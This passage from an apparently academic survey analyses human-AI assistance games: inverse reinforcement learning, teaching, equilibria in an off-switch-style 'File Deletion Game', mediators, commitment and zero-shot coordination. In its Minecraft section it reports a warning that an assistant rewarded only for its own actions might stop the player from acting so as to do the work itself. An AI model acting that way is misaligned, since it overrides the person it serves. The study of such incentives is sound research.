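They also prove a limit on the assistant's mistakes for one class of tasks. Before each of the user's actions, the assistant offers help with one possible action, such as opening a door. A wrong offer does no harm, and the user always accepts help with an action she considers good. The assistant offers the action that suits the most probable group of remaining goals. If the user declines, goals with at least half of the remaining probability are ruled out. With eight equally likely goals, the assistant therefore makes at most three mistakes.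 In general, the expected number of mistakes is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal is at the start.

The assistant may not know the user's policy at first. Fern and colleagues start from the Boltzmann model and treat its predictions as a fixed number of past observations. Suppose the model predicts that the user will take an action 70% of the time, and this prediction counts as ten observations. If the user then takes the action on only two of the next ten occasions, the estimate falls to (7 + 2)/20 = 45%. The assistant can therefore help immediately and still adjust to a particular user's habits.

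In the Minecraft game, A can't list the possible goals, since there are more than $10^{400}$ of them. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. Early in training the assistant didn't know what to build, so most of the blocks it placed were wrong and reduced the reward, and it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly. But the assistant and player then no longer share a payoff, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the assistant might stop the player from acting so that it could do the work itself.

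The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the player will do next. During training, the algorithm uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions and choose a promising one. With a simulated player based on imitation, the resulting assistant built 27% of the goal structure and reduced the player's own building actions from about 200 to 158. The first PPO assistant contributed nothing. AssistanceZero finds an approximate best response, since nobody can compute the exact one in a game this large.

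### Paperclips, staples and the incentive to teach

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what a person wants from her behaviour, usually by assuming that she acts optimally or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that IRL is part of a best response to a particular human policy. They consider tasks in which H first gives a demonstration and the robot then acts alone. An "expert demonstrator" maximises her reward on her own turn, as if there were no robot. The robot's best response is to use IRL to find the probability of each value of $\theta$, and then act optimally for the average $\theta$.

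In the paperclip example, where H earns $\theta$ per paperclip and $1 - \theta$ per staple, an expert makes two staples if $\theta < 1/2$ and two paperclips if $\theta > 1/2$. After seeing two staples, the robot knows that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4. Making 90 staples is then worth 90 × 3/4 = 67.5 on average, while making 50 of each is worth 50, so the robot should make the staples. If H makes one of each, IRL implies that $\theta$ is exactly 1/2, and the robot should make 50 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 staples would be worth 45. An expert makes one of each with probability zero, so the robot's response to that choice doesn't affect its expected payoff with her, but it greatly affects the payoff of an H who is considering a different policy.

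If the robot's policy stays fixed, H's best response is to make one of each whenever $\theta$ is in the range found earlier, 41/92 to 51/92, which happens about 11% of the time. The expert policy is therefore not her best response to a robot that responds best to it.

The robot then has no reason to change its policy. If H makes two staples, the robot now knows that $\theta$ is below 41/92, so it is even more confident in making 90 staples. If H makes one of each, the average $\theta$ is still 1/2. Alternating best responses therefore reaches an equilibrium here after H changes policy once. Researchers also use this method to search for good policy pairs.

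Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the incentive to teach in a simulation with a robot on a grid. The payoff at each position depended on its distance from several fixed points, with weights that only H knew. A simulated H steered the robot for the first half of the game. The robot used IRL to estimate the weights, then acted alone from a random position. In one condition, H was an expert demonstrator. In the other, she followed an approximate best response that gave up some reward to make her demonstration more informative. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. In the paper's illustrated example, the teaching H visited both good areas.

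The experiment used 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features of the grid. Teaching did significantly better on all three measures (p < 0.0001): the reward the robot lost through not knowing the true weights, and two measures of how wrong its estimates were. On the two measures of error, the advantage was larger with 3 features, perhaps because there was less to teach. Both human policies were computer programs, so the experiment measured what H gains by teaching, and we need other evidence to know whether people teach.

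A second simulation varied how rational the robot expected H to be. The robot lost least when it expected her to be fairly but not perfectly rational. It learned nothing from watching her if it expected her to behave randomly. If it expected perfect behaviour, many weights led it to predict the same path, so she had no way to show it which were right.

### When H adapts to A

The obvious objection is that A's policy is a best response only while H keeps to hers. Once she knows how A reacts, she may have a reason to change her policy, and if A's model of her is fixed, A can then misread her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate this with a robot that helps H build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and H and the robot will each add one. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the L shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block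 earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

Suppose the robot assumes that H builds as if she were alone. For the wide shape she would place a block at the side. For the L shape she could start with either block, so she would choose the side half the time. If the robot gives the wide shape a prior probability $b$ and sees her place a block at the side, its new probability is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}.$$

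This is below 1/2 whenever $b < 1/3$. At $b = 1/4$, for example, it is 0.4, so the robot places its block on top and completes the L. If H puts her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the L. She cannot get the wide shape, whatever she does. Assuming she is more rational does not help, since the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add one more round of reasoning. Suppose H knows how this robot draws inferences and knows that the robot occasionally chooses a worse action. If she wants the L, she now prefers to put her block on top, because the robot is then less likely to go wrong, and if she wants the wide shape, she prefers the side. A robot that responds to this H can tell from her first block which shape she wants, so they always earn 2, the maximum. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round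 reaches an optimal pair if, for every goal, H has an action that is best for that goal and no other and that gives up no payoff. In the paperclip example, H has to give up some payoff to teach the robot, so this guarantee does not apply.

But a robot that expects teaching may misread a person who isn't teaching. With $b = 1/4$, the average payoffs in the block example are:

| | H builds as if alone | H teaches |
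|---|---|---|
| **Robot assumes she builds as if alone** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Robot assumes she teaches** | 1.25 | 2 |

If H wants the L and happens to start at the side, the second robot wrongly builds at the side too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that others have raised this concern. They answer that such a robot is more responsive to what H does even if its model of her is wrong, which gives her more control over the result. This is true in the example, where she can get either shape with the second robot. But someone who doesn't know how the robot interprets her actions can't use that control, and the first robot does better with her on average.

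A can also be uncertain which kind of human it is dealing with, and respond to the mixture of possible human policies. In the block example, A should treat a block at the side as a sign of the wide shape if the probability that H is teaching is above 1/3. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant of this general type, which gives advice and plans under uncertainty about the person's preferences and biases.

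Another problem with the objection is that a fixed policy can describe a person who learns, because a policy in a repeated game can depend on everything that has happened so far. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, include the human's internal state in the hidden state of A's POMDP, along with a rule for how she updates her beliefs. In their example, a woman asks a self-driving car to take her to a vegan restaurant, but she will take over the controls if it passes too close to a doughnut shop. The car can predict this and make a short detour. The person and the machine may disagree about what is optimal in this model, so it is not strictly a common-payoff game, but the same method works when they agree.

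Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, let H respond to A directly. A commits to a policy, H sees it and chooses hers, and A takes her reaction into account when it commits. If $\pi^H(\pi^A)$ is H's response to $\pi^A$, then A solves

$$\max_{\pi^A} V\big(\pi^H(\pi^A), \pi^A\big) \le V^*.$$

If H always gives a best response, the two sides are equal, because A can commit to its half of an optimal pair. In the File Deletion Game where legacy code on version 2.0 has a payoff of -6, A could announce that it will only ask about modern code. A rational H would then approve on version 2.0, and their payoff would be 5/4 instead of 0. If H responds imperfectly, as a Boltzmann-rational human does, A may do better with a policy that is easier for her to respond to.

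These methods replace a model of what H does with a model of how she changes. Designers may have little data on such changes until people have used the assistant, and Fern and colleagues already note that an assistant will often have users whose policies it does not know. It can learn about these users as it works with them, but only within the range of behaviour its model allows.

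## The case for Nash and perfect Bayesian equilibrium

If H and A adapt to each other, an analyst cannot treat either policy as fixed. Suppose each player keeps changing its own policy as long as a change would raise the payoff. The process stops when neither player can raise the payoff by changing its own policy. The resulting pair is a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

The main reason to judge players who choose separately by equilibrium rather than by the optimum is that they may not reach the optimum. *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (Baruah, Teli and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a Nash equilibrium as what one can expect from players who do not communicate before the game. Xu and colleagues mention two ways for a team to reach its optimum. A manager who knows everything the members know can compute it, or the members can work out each other's strategies by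 communicating. H and A may have neither a manager nor a chance to talk. To predict how they will behave, an analyst then has to consider all the equilibria, because results about the best one apply only if the players reach it.

### Three equilibria of the File Deletion Game

Seven of the 36 deterministic policy pairs in the File Deletion Game are Nash equilibria. One gives a payoff of 7/4, two give 3/4 and four give 1/2. The table shows the value of each of A's actions, given H's policy, for one equilibrium at each payoff. The action A takes is in bold.

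| H's policy (value) | Run legacy | Wait on legacy | Switch off on legacy | Run modern | Wait on modern | Switch off on modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves only on 2.0 (7/4) | **1** | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | **5/2** | 0 |
| Approves only on 1.0 (3/4) | 1 | **3/2** | 0 | 0 | −5/2 | **0** |
| Always approves (1/2) | **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

No entry in a row exceeds the bold entry for the same kind of code, so A cannot gain by changing its policy. We still have to check whether H can gain by changing its own.

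In the policy pair with payoff 7/4, a request means modern code, and in the pair with payoff 3/4, it means legacy code. In both pairs, H approves only on the version where that code works, so she cannot do better. In the pair with payoff 1/2, A never asks, so no change to H's policy would affect the payoff.

Both players have to switch policies at once to raise the value from 3/4 to 7/4. If A alone switches to its half of the best pair, it starts asking about modern code while H still approves on version 1.0. Her computer then crashes in one state out of four, and the value falls to (3 − 1 − 5 + 0)/4 = −3/4. If H alone switches, she approves legacy code on the version where it fails, and the value falls to −1/4. Each player therefore has a good reason to keep its current policy, even if it knows that a better pair exists.

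### Where separate improvements lead

The equilibrium the players reach can depend on details that look unimportant. Suppose H starts by approving every request, the players take turns choosing a best response, and H changes her policy only if that would help. In the last row of the table, running and waiting tie on legacy code and all three actions tie on modern code, so A has six equally good policies.

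If A picks either of the two policies that wait on modern code, H responds by approving only on version 2.0, and they end up with a payoff of 7/4. If A waits only on legacy code, H approves only on version 1.0, and they stop at 3/4. If A never waits, they stop immediately at 1/2. Two of the six policies lead to each outcome, so an A that breaks ties at random would earn 1 on average, even though every step was a best response.

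*On the Optimality of Implicit Feedback in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies a problem where a transmitter and a receiver share a reward. It uses this kind of alternation because optimising both policies together would take more computation. The method guarantees only a local optimum, which in a game with a common payoff is a Nash equilibrium.

Whether a pair is an equilibrium also depends on which policies the players may switch to. The pair worth 1 is the best pair in which A always waits, but A would gain by running legacy code. Baruah and colleagues find a similar effect in a game where players measure a shared quantum system and the second player sees a noisy signal of what the first one did. Past a certain noise level, the best pair within a simple class of measurements is no longer an equilibrium, because a player can gain by using a strategy from outside the class. An optimal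 pair is therefore guaranteed to be an equilibrium only if it is optimal over all the policies to which a player could switch. In the transmitter problem, if the transmitter's possible histories stay synchronised, an equilibrium among policies that do not change over time remains an equilibrium when the agents may use their whole history.

### How much an equilibrium can lose

Garrido-Merchán proves that the gap between an equilibrium and the optimum can be arbitrarily large. In the proof's example, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 0 if both choose 0, $K$ if both choose 1, and $-P$ if their choices differ, where $K$ and $P$ are positive. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone lowers the payoff from 0 to $-P$. The optimum is $K$, so the gap is also $K$, which can be any positive number.

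The proof establishes that such equilibria exist, but we should also ask how firmly the players are stuck. If a player believes that the other will choose 1 with probability $q$, then choosing 1 is better when

$$qK - (1-q)P > -qP, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > \frac{P}{K + 2P}.$$

When the gap is large compared with the penalty, a slight suspicion that the partner might choose 1 gets the players out of the bad equilibrium. With $K = 100$ and $P = 1$, a probability of 1% is enough. A larger penalty raises this threshold, but never to 1/2.

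Garrido-Merchán explains the bad equilibrium by a conflict between two criteria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium has the highest payoff, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do. Agents that learn separately and explore at random tend to settle on the risk-dominant one. In this two-action game, however, the criteria agree. The threshold is below 1/2, so a player who considers both choices equally likely should choose 1. The criteria can conflict when there are three actions. Suppose each player picks the left door, the right door or neither. The players get 10 if they pick the same door, −20 if they pick different doors, 1 if both stay out and 0 if only one does. Against a partner who picks at random, either door yields −10/3 on average and staying out yields 1/3. Staying out is therefore safer, but if both players do it, they are in an equilibrium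 that yields 1 instead of 10.

Players can also be stuck in an equilibrium where they ignore what they know. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a victim is behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They earn 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of 20, they do best by ignoring their signals and always entering the same door, which earns 0 on average. If the penalty is only 2, both should follow their signals, which earns an average of 5.36.

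At a penalty of 10, following the signals is still optimal and earns 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32 × 10 = 2.8. But it is now also an equilibrium for both rescuers to always enter the left door. A rescuer whose signal points right expects −6 if she follows her partner through the left door (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10), and −10 if she goes right, because they split up. She would act on her signal only if she thought there was at least a 29% chance that her partner was following signals. For every penalty between 6 and 18.75, both rescuers would do better if they both followed their signals, but neither gains by switching alone.

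### What perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out

Nash equilibrium does not constrain choices that a player never has to make. Suppose A runs legacy code and switches itself off on modern code, and H would refuse every request. A has no better reply, because asking would lead to a payoff of 0. H has no better reply either, because A never asks. The pair is a Nash equilibrium worth 1/2, but it depends on H's plan to refuse, and we can ask whether she would really refuse if A asked.

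A perfect Bayesian equilibrium answers this by adding beliefs to the policy pair. Each choice must be optimal given what the player believes at that point, and the beliefs must follow from the policies by Bayes' rule wherever the policies make that point possible. In the File Deletion Game, the relevant belief is the probability $\mu$ that H assigns to modern code when A asks her. A does not see the version, so its request cannot depend on it, and $\mu$ should be the same on both versions. Approving is then worth

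$$3(1-\mu) - 5\mu = 3 - 8\mu \ \text{ on version 1.0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -(1-\mu) + 5\mu = 6\mu - 1 \ \text{ on version 2.0}.$$

H should approve on version 1.0 if $\mu$ is below 3/8, and on version 2.0 if it is above 1/6. Every value of $\mu$ meets at least one of these conditions, so no belief justifies refusing on both versions. This rules out two of the seven Nash equilibria, both of which have H refusing every request.

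The equilibrium at 1/2 in which H would approve every request survives. It requires a $\mu$ between 1/6 and 3/8. With $\mu = 1/4$, for example, approving is worth 1 on version 1.0 and 1/2 on version 2.0. Bayes' rule allows this belief because a request has probability zero in this equilibrium, and the rule does not restrict beliefs after events of probability zero.

The choice of 1/4 for H's belief is arguably arbitrary. Given that H always approves, A neither gains nor loses by asking about either kind of code, so H could reasonably keep the prior of 1/2. She would then approve only on version 2.0, A would start asking about modern code, and they would reach 7/4. But ruling out 1/4 requires a stronger condition than perfect Bayesian equilibrium imposes, and this argument would not rule out the equilibrium at 3/4. There, A asks about legacy code on both versions, so Bayes' rule fixes H's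 belief at $\mu = 0$, which is correct. Requiring sensible beliefs therefore does not single out the optimum, since players who share a payoff and reason without error can still earn less than half of what they could.

### Trembling hands

Another way to constrain what players would do in situations that never arise is to assume that they occasionally make mistakes. This idea goes back to Reinhard Selten. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) defines an $\epsilon$-perfect equilibrium as a strategy profile in which every action has positive probability, but any action that is not a best response has probability at most $\epsilon$. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of such equilibria as $\epsilon$ goes to zero.

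Perfect equilibrium rules out some bad equilibria of common-payoff games. Suppose that two players each receive 1 if both choose the first of two actions and 0 otherwise. If both choose the second action, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose the first action by mistake, the first action is strictly better. Anagnostides and colleagues introduce perfect equilibrium with a game of this kind, and show that perfect equilibria can be arbitrarily more efficient than other equilibria, including those that learning methods such as gradient descent typically reach. They also show that this improvement is not general, since in a class of congestion games, where players compete for roads or other resources, known worst-case examples of inefficient Nash equilibria carry over to perfect equilibria.

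In the File Deletion Game, trembling-hand perfection does not help much, because the equilibrium worth 3/4 and the equilibrium worth 1/2 in which H always approves both satisfy it. In the first, H's choices are strictly better than the alternatives, so sufficiently rare slips by A cannot change them, and slips by H do not change A's ranking enough to matter. For the second, suppose A slips into waiting with probability $\epsilon$ on legacy code and $\epsilon/3$ on modern code, and H wrongly refuses with probability $\epsilon$ on each version. A request then means modern code with probability 1/4, so H is right to intend to approve. Waiting on legacy code is worth $1 - \epsilon$ to A, slightly less than running it, and waiting on modern code is worth 0, the same as switching off, so A still cannot gain by waiting. The definition allows these unequal slips. If A slipped equally often on both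 kinds of code, H would refuse on version 1.0 and this would no longer be an equilibrium.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium restricts the slips further by requiring mistakes that lose more payoff to be much rarer than those that lose less. The equilibrium at 1/2 still meets this requirement. If H believes that a request means modern code with probability 2/7, a wrong refusal lowers her payoff by 5/7 on either version, so neither slip has to be rarer than the other. If she makes three slips on version 1.0 for every four on version 2.0, then mistakenly waiting on legacy code lowers A's payoff by as much as mistakenly waiting on modern code. A's slips can then occur in the ratio of 5 to 2 that produces her belief.

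### Optimal pairs and choices that never arise

An optimal policy pair can include a bad policy for H, because the expected payoff counts only situations that arise. In the File Deletion Game, A asks H on both versions, so the best pair determines her whole policy. But suppose that A can see the version as well as the code. Garber and colleagues prove that an A that knows everything H knows never needs to ask her. It can run the code in the two compatible cases and switch off in the others, which earns the maximum of 2. Any policy for H then forms an optimal pair with A's, including one that approves modern code on version 1.0 and refuses it on version 2.0. If A asked by mistake, that policy would do as badly as possible with modern code, but maximising the expected payoff gives no reason to prefer a better one.

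We can repair this without giving up the optimum. We require each player to take every available action with probability at least $\epsilon$ after every observation, and let $(\pi^H_\epsilon, \pi^A_\epsilon)$ be an optimal pair among the policies that meet this requirement. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, these pairs have at least one limit point, because the set of random policies is closed and bounded, and every limit point has the two properties we want.

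Any limit of the pairs $(\pi^H_\epsilon, \pi^A_\epsilon)$ as $\epsilon \to 0$ is trembling-hand perfect. Each pair is optimal in its restricted game, so neither player can improve on it alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of that game. Anagnostides and colleagues note that such an equilibrium is $\epsilon$-perfect in the original game, and a limit of $\epsilon$-perfect equilibria is perfect by definition.

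It is also optimal. Take an optimal pair of the original game and change it just enough to meet the requirement. If no player has more than $m$ actions, each player departs from its plan with probability at most $(m-1)\epsilon$. Writing $R$ for the difference between the highest and the lowest payoff, we get

$$V^* - 2(m-1)\epsilon R \;\le\; V(\pi^H_\epsilon, \pi^A_\epsilon) \;\le\; V^*.$$

As $\epsilon$ vanishes, the left side approaches $V^*$. The value of a pair changes continuously with the probabilities, so the limit earns exactly $V^*$.

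The limit is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. For every positive $\epsilon$, requests have positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines what H believes when she gets one. Her choice in the limit is optimal given the limit of those beliefs. In the example where A sees everything, A waits only by accident and equally often in all four states. H therefore learns nothing from a request, and under the repair she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. Her choices could differ under another assumption about A's slips, so the repair is only as convincing as the assumption that all slips are equally likely.

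Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, prove a stronger result for a larger class of games, those with a potential. A potential is a function of all the players' strategies that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who switches strategy alone, so a common payoff is its own potential. They show that, under a continuity condition that finite games meet, the strategies that maximise the potential include a strategically stable set of deterministic equilibria. Stability is more demanding than perfection because a stable set has to withstand every pattern of small slips, while a perfect equilibrium has to withstand only one. So at least one optimal pair does not rely on unreasonable plans, though a critic can still object that H and A may fail to reach the optimum.

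### Shared coins, mediators and messages

Several cases lie between players choosing separately and players planning together. In one of these, correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws recommendations from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each player only its own. Each player follows its recommendation because it expects no gain from deviating. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, study several versions of this idea for players who share an interest but observe different things. For a given solution concept, they call one set of observations better than another if it allows a highest payoff at least as large.

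A mediator who does not know what the players have observed cannot raise the optimum, for the same reason that a shared coin cannot. This is true whether the mediator tells a player its whole policy or only the action for the observation it has made. Correlation can still add equilibrium payoffs between the existing ones. If a public coin toss decides between the equilibria at 7/4 and 3/4, H and A earn 5/4 on average, and neither can gain by deviating after seeing the coin.

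A mediator who knows the observations can do more, sometimes without revealing anything about them. In the earlier game with two random bits, the players' answers should differ exactly when both saw a 1. The mediator tosses a coin and tells one player the result as its answer. It tells the other player the opposite answer if both bits are 1, and the same answer otherwise. Each player's answer looks like an ordinary coin toss, so neither learns anything about the other's bit. Yet they always succeed, while on their own they succeed at most three times out of four. Lehrer and colleagues call solutions of this kind belief-invariant. In the File Deletion Game, even such a mediator cannot get H and A above 7/4.

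To do better there, H or A has to learn something about what the other saw, or the players have to report their observations to the mediator, as in a communication equilibrium. Because H and A share a payoff, neither can gain by lying if the mediator already secures the best result from true reports. If their payoffs conflicted, one would have to check that neither gains by lying. With truthful reports to the mediator, H and A can earn 2. They can also earn 2 without a mediator if A can report the code type to H.

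Lehrer and colleagues also provide the general rule that Garber and colleagues use to compare observations in off-switch games. The rule is that adding noise to the players' observations never raises the optimal payoff if each player's noisy observation depends only on its own original observation and perhaps a shared coin. Without this restriction, H's noisy observation could depend on what A saw. She might then learn the code type from it, and the value would rise from 7/4 to 2.

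A channel raises the best equilibrium payoff but does not remove the inferior equilibria. Suppose that A picks its message at random, regardless of what it has seen, and H ignores the message. Neither gains by changing this alone, because H can learn nothing from the messages and A cannot influence her through them. The players can then play as they did without the channel, for a payoff of 7/4, 3/4 or 1/2. An analyst who looks only at optimal pairs would conclude that the channel is worth 1/4 and miss that it is worth this much only if the players start to use it.

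### When one player commits first

Game theorists call the arrangement that Kleine Büning and colleagues study, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds to it, a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. If A is the leader in the File Deletion Game, it can look up what each of its nine policies would earn once H responds as well as she can:

| | Run modern | Wait on modern | Switch off on modern |
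|---|---|---|---|
| **Run legacy** | 1/2 | 7/4 | 1/2 |
| **Wait on legacy** | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| **Switch off on legacy** | 0 | 5/4 | 0 |

As the leader, A would choose to run legacy code and wait on modern code, which is its half of the optimal pair. If H led instead, she would choose her half by announcing that she approves only on version 2.0. A leader who shares the follower's payoff can always secure $V^*$ this way, so the inferior equilibria disappear.

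A shared payoff also removes two complications of ordinary leader-follower games. First, responses that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader, whereas with different payoffs the follower may pick one that hurts the leader. Second, A has no reason to abandon its part of the optimal pair after the follower has responded, because the pair is an equilibrium, whereas a leader with its own interests might want to break its commitment. If A had instead committed to always wait, it would be tempted to run legacy code.

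Commitment works because H learns A's policy and can rely on it. If A announces nothing and the players have no history together, H has to guess, which is as much a problem for reaching an equilibrium as for reaching the optimum. Even if H knows that A follows some equilibrium, she doesn't know whether a request means modern code or legacy code. If A plays its part of the equilibrium worth 7/4 while H plays her part of the one worth 3/4, they earn −3/4, less than if A had stayed switched off. The claim that players without communication will at least reach mutual best responses is therefore convincing only when they have time to adjust to each other, or some other way to form correct expectations. They could form such expectations by working out the optimum, since the File Deletion Game has only one best equilibrium. If both can find it and each expects the other to do so, they have a reason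 to play it.

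## The case for policies that need no prior agreement

Philosophers have disagreed about whether two strangers can rationally expect each other to play the best pair of policies, even in very simple games. Computer scientists have looked for policies that work when several pairs are equally good.

### The Hi-Lo game

In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each receives 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ. High looks like the obvious choice, but both choosing Low is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1.

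A player who thinks that her partner will choose High with probability $q$ expects $2q$ from High and $1-q$ from Low, so she should choose High if $q > 1/3$. She therefore needs some reason to expect High from him. But his choice depends in turn on what he expects from her, and so on. Even if both are rational and know this about each other, they will both choose Low if each expects Low from the other.

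She could end this regress by treating his two choices as equally likely, which makes High the better choice, but she would be right only by luck. Suppose instead that the players get 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, −20 if only the first player chooses High, and 0 if only the second does. If each treats the other's choices as equally likely, the first player chooses Low (an expected payoff of 1/2, against −5 for High) and the second chooses High (5, against −9.5 for Low). They get 0, although both know they could have got 10.

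Robert Sugden, Michael Bacharach and Natalie Gold argue that players should ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what my partner will do?", which leaves them stuck in the regress. A player who asks what "we" should do can compare the pairs directly, see that both choosing High is best, and do her part. They call this team reasoning. It takes more than a shared payoff, since the players in Hi-Lo already want exactly the same thing and the regress still arises. The economists' theory of teams also ranks whole sets of rules, but there an organiser can assign the rules, whereas team reasoners have to arrive at them separately.

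This leaves open when a player should reason as a member of a team. Sugden thinks she needs some assurance that the others are doing so too. Bacharach considered teams whose members may fail to reason this way. Suppose each player reasons as a team member with probability $\omega$ and otherwise chooses Low out of habit. If the team's plan is High, the players' expected payoff is $2\omega^2 + (1-\omega)^2$. If the plan is Low, they always get 1. High is the better plan only if $\omega > 2/3$, so a good team reasoner may choose Low with an unreliable partner.

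In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed principles for choosing between equilibria, including payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone. If rational players accept this principle and know that others accept it, each expects the other to choose High and so chooses High. Team reasoners object that this assumes what needs explaining, because a player who reasons only about her own choice has no reason to think that her partner will be guided by payoff dominance. Harsanyi later gave priority to risk dominance.

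Thomas Schelling argued that people can coordinate by choosing the option that stands out, which he called a focal point. Two friends who lose each other in New York without having agreed on a meeting place can still meet if one place seems more obvious than the rest. In Hi-Lo, the option with the higher payoff stands out. This plausibly explains how people succeed, but it does not end the regress for a player who doubts that her partner will notice the same option or choose it.

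For H and A, the practical difficulty of coordinating is smaller than the philosophical one. The File Deletion Game contains a version of Hi-Lo in which each player chooses between its policy from a pair worth 7/4 and its policy from a pair worth 3/4. Given the payoffs for mismatched policies, A should play its policy from the better pair if it thinks there is more than a 3/7 chance that H will play hers. H's threshold is 2/7. Neither player needs to be confident that the other will play their part of the better pair, and A's designers can also make it a team reasoner.

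### Levers that nobody can tell apart

Team reasoning requires a single best pair of policies. If several pairs tie for best, players can't follow the instruction "do your part in the best pair". In an example from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

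There are nine optimal pairs of deterministic policies, one for each lever that pays 1. But the players have no common names for these levers and cannot tell them apart by their payoffs. If each picks one at random, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. Only one lever pays 0.9, so two strangers can both identify it and earn 0.9 every time. If all ten levers paid 1, strangers could average only 0.1, so lowering one lever's payoff helps them by giving them something to coordinate on.

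Hu and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called other-play. The usual way to train a team is self-play, which looks for the pair with the highest value $V(\pi^H, \pi^A)$. Other-play maximises an average instead:

$$V_{\text{OP}}(\pi^H, \pi^A) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[V(\pi^H, \phi(\pi^A))\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged, and $\phi(\pi^A)$ is A's policy after the relabelling $\phi$. All relabellings in $\Phi$ are equally likely. In the lever game, $\Phi$ contains every reordering of the nine levers with a payoff of 1. In every training round, each player sees the game under its own random relabelling, so the two cannot settle on an arbitrary lever.

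Relabelling both policies in the same way does not change the payoff. The average is therefore the same as if each player's policy underwent its own independent relabelling, which is the situation of two strangers. If they choose the 0.9 lever with probabilities $x$ and $y$, and otherwise pick blindly among the other nine, they expect

$$0.9\,xy + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-x)(1-y).$$

This is largest at $x = y = 1$. Other-play does not always favour the odd lever, though. If two levers have a payoff of 1 and a third has a payoff of 0.4, strangers should pick at random between the first two, which gives an expected payoff of 0.5.

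The 0.9 lever is a good choice only with a partner who might also choose it. A partner trained by self-play never does, since it always chooses a lever that pays 1. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the best response to a population of such partners is to pick one of the nine levers that pay 1. Other-play therefore assumes that the partner's designers have also prepared it to meet strangers. This need not be a strong assumption, because in the lever game an 11% chance of meeting such a partner is enough to make the 0.9 lever the better choice. Other researchers do not make this assumption. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) contrasts methods that avoid conventions with methods that train an agent against many different partners, which amounts to a best response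 to a varied population.

The same reasoning applies to the variant of the File Deletion Game in which compatible code earns 5 and incompatible code loses 1. Exchanging the two versions and the two kinds of code leaves this game unchanged, so its two conventions, each worth 9/4, are relabellings of each other. Strangers who follow one or the other at random earn 3/2. Under other-play, neither player can treat one version or one kind of code differently from the other. Suppose that A runs the code unasked with probability $a$ and waits with probability $b$, and that H approves with probability $p$. The code then runs with probability $a + bp$ in every state and is worth 2 on average when it does, so the value is $2(a + bp)$. A can reach the maximum of 2 by running all code without asking. Two strangers then earn 1/4 less than a pair that has agreed on a convention, and they make no use of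 H's knowledge of the version.

### When other-play leaves a tie

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best rule that designers could agree on if they share no labels. Their argument assumes that only one policy pair maximises the other-play objective, but Treutlein and colleagues found a counterexample. In it, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds, and they see each other's first choice before making their second. They get 1 in each round if their choices match and −1 if they don't.

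In the first round the players can only choose at random. If they fail to match, they choose at random again. If they match, they can either both repeat their choice or both switch. Under either plan they earn 0 on average in the first round, and a certain 1 in the second round in the half of cases where they matched, so each plan is worth 1/2 on average. Both plans maximise the other-play objective. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, and their average total is −1/2. If half of all training runs learn each plan, players from separate runs earn 0 on average.

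Treutlein and colleagues define a label-free coordination game. Each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly chosen labels, trains a pair of policies on it, and keeps only the policy for its own player. These policies then play together. The label-free coordination problem is to find one learning algorithm that earns as much as possible when every designer uses it. An algorithm that sometimes learns to repeat and sometimes to switch satisfies the definition of other-play but does not solve this problem.

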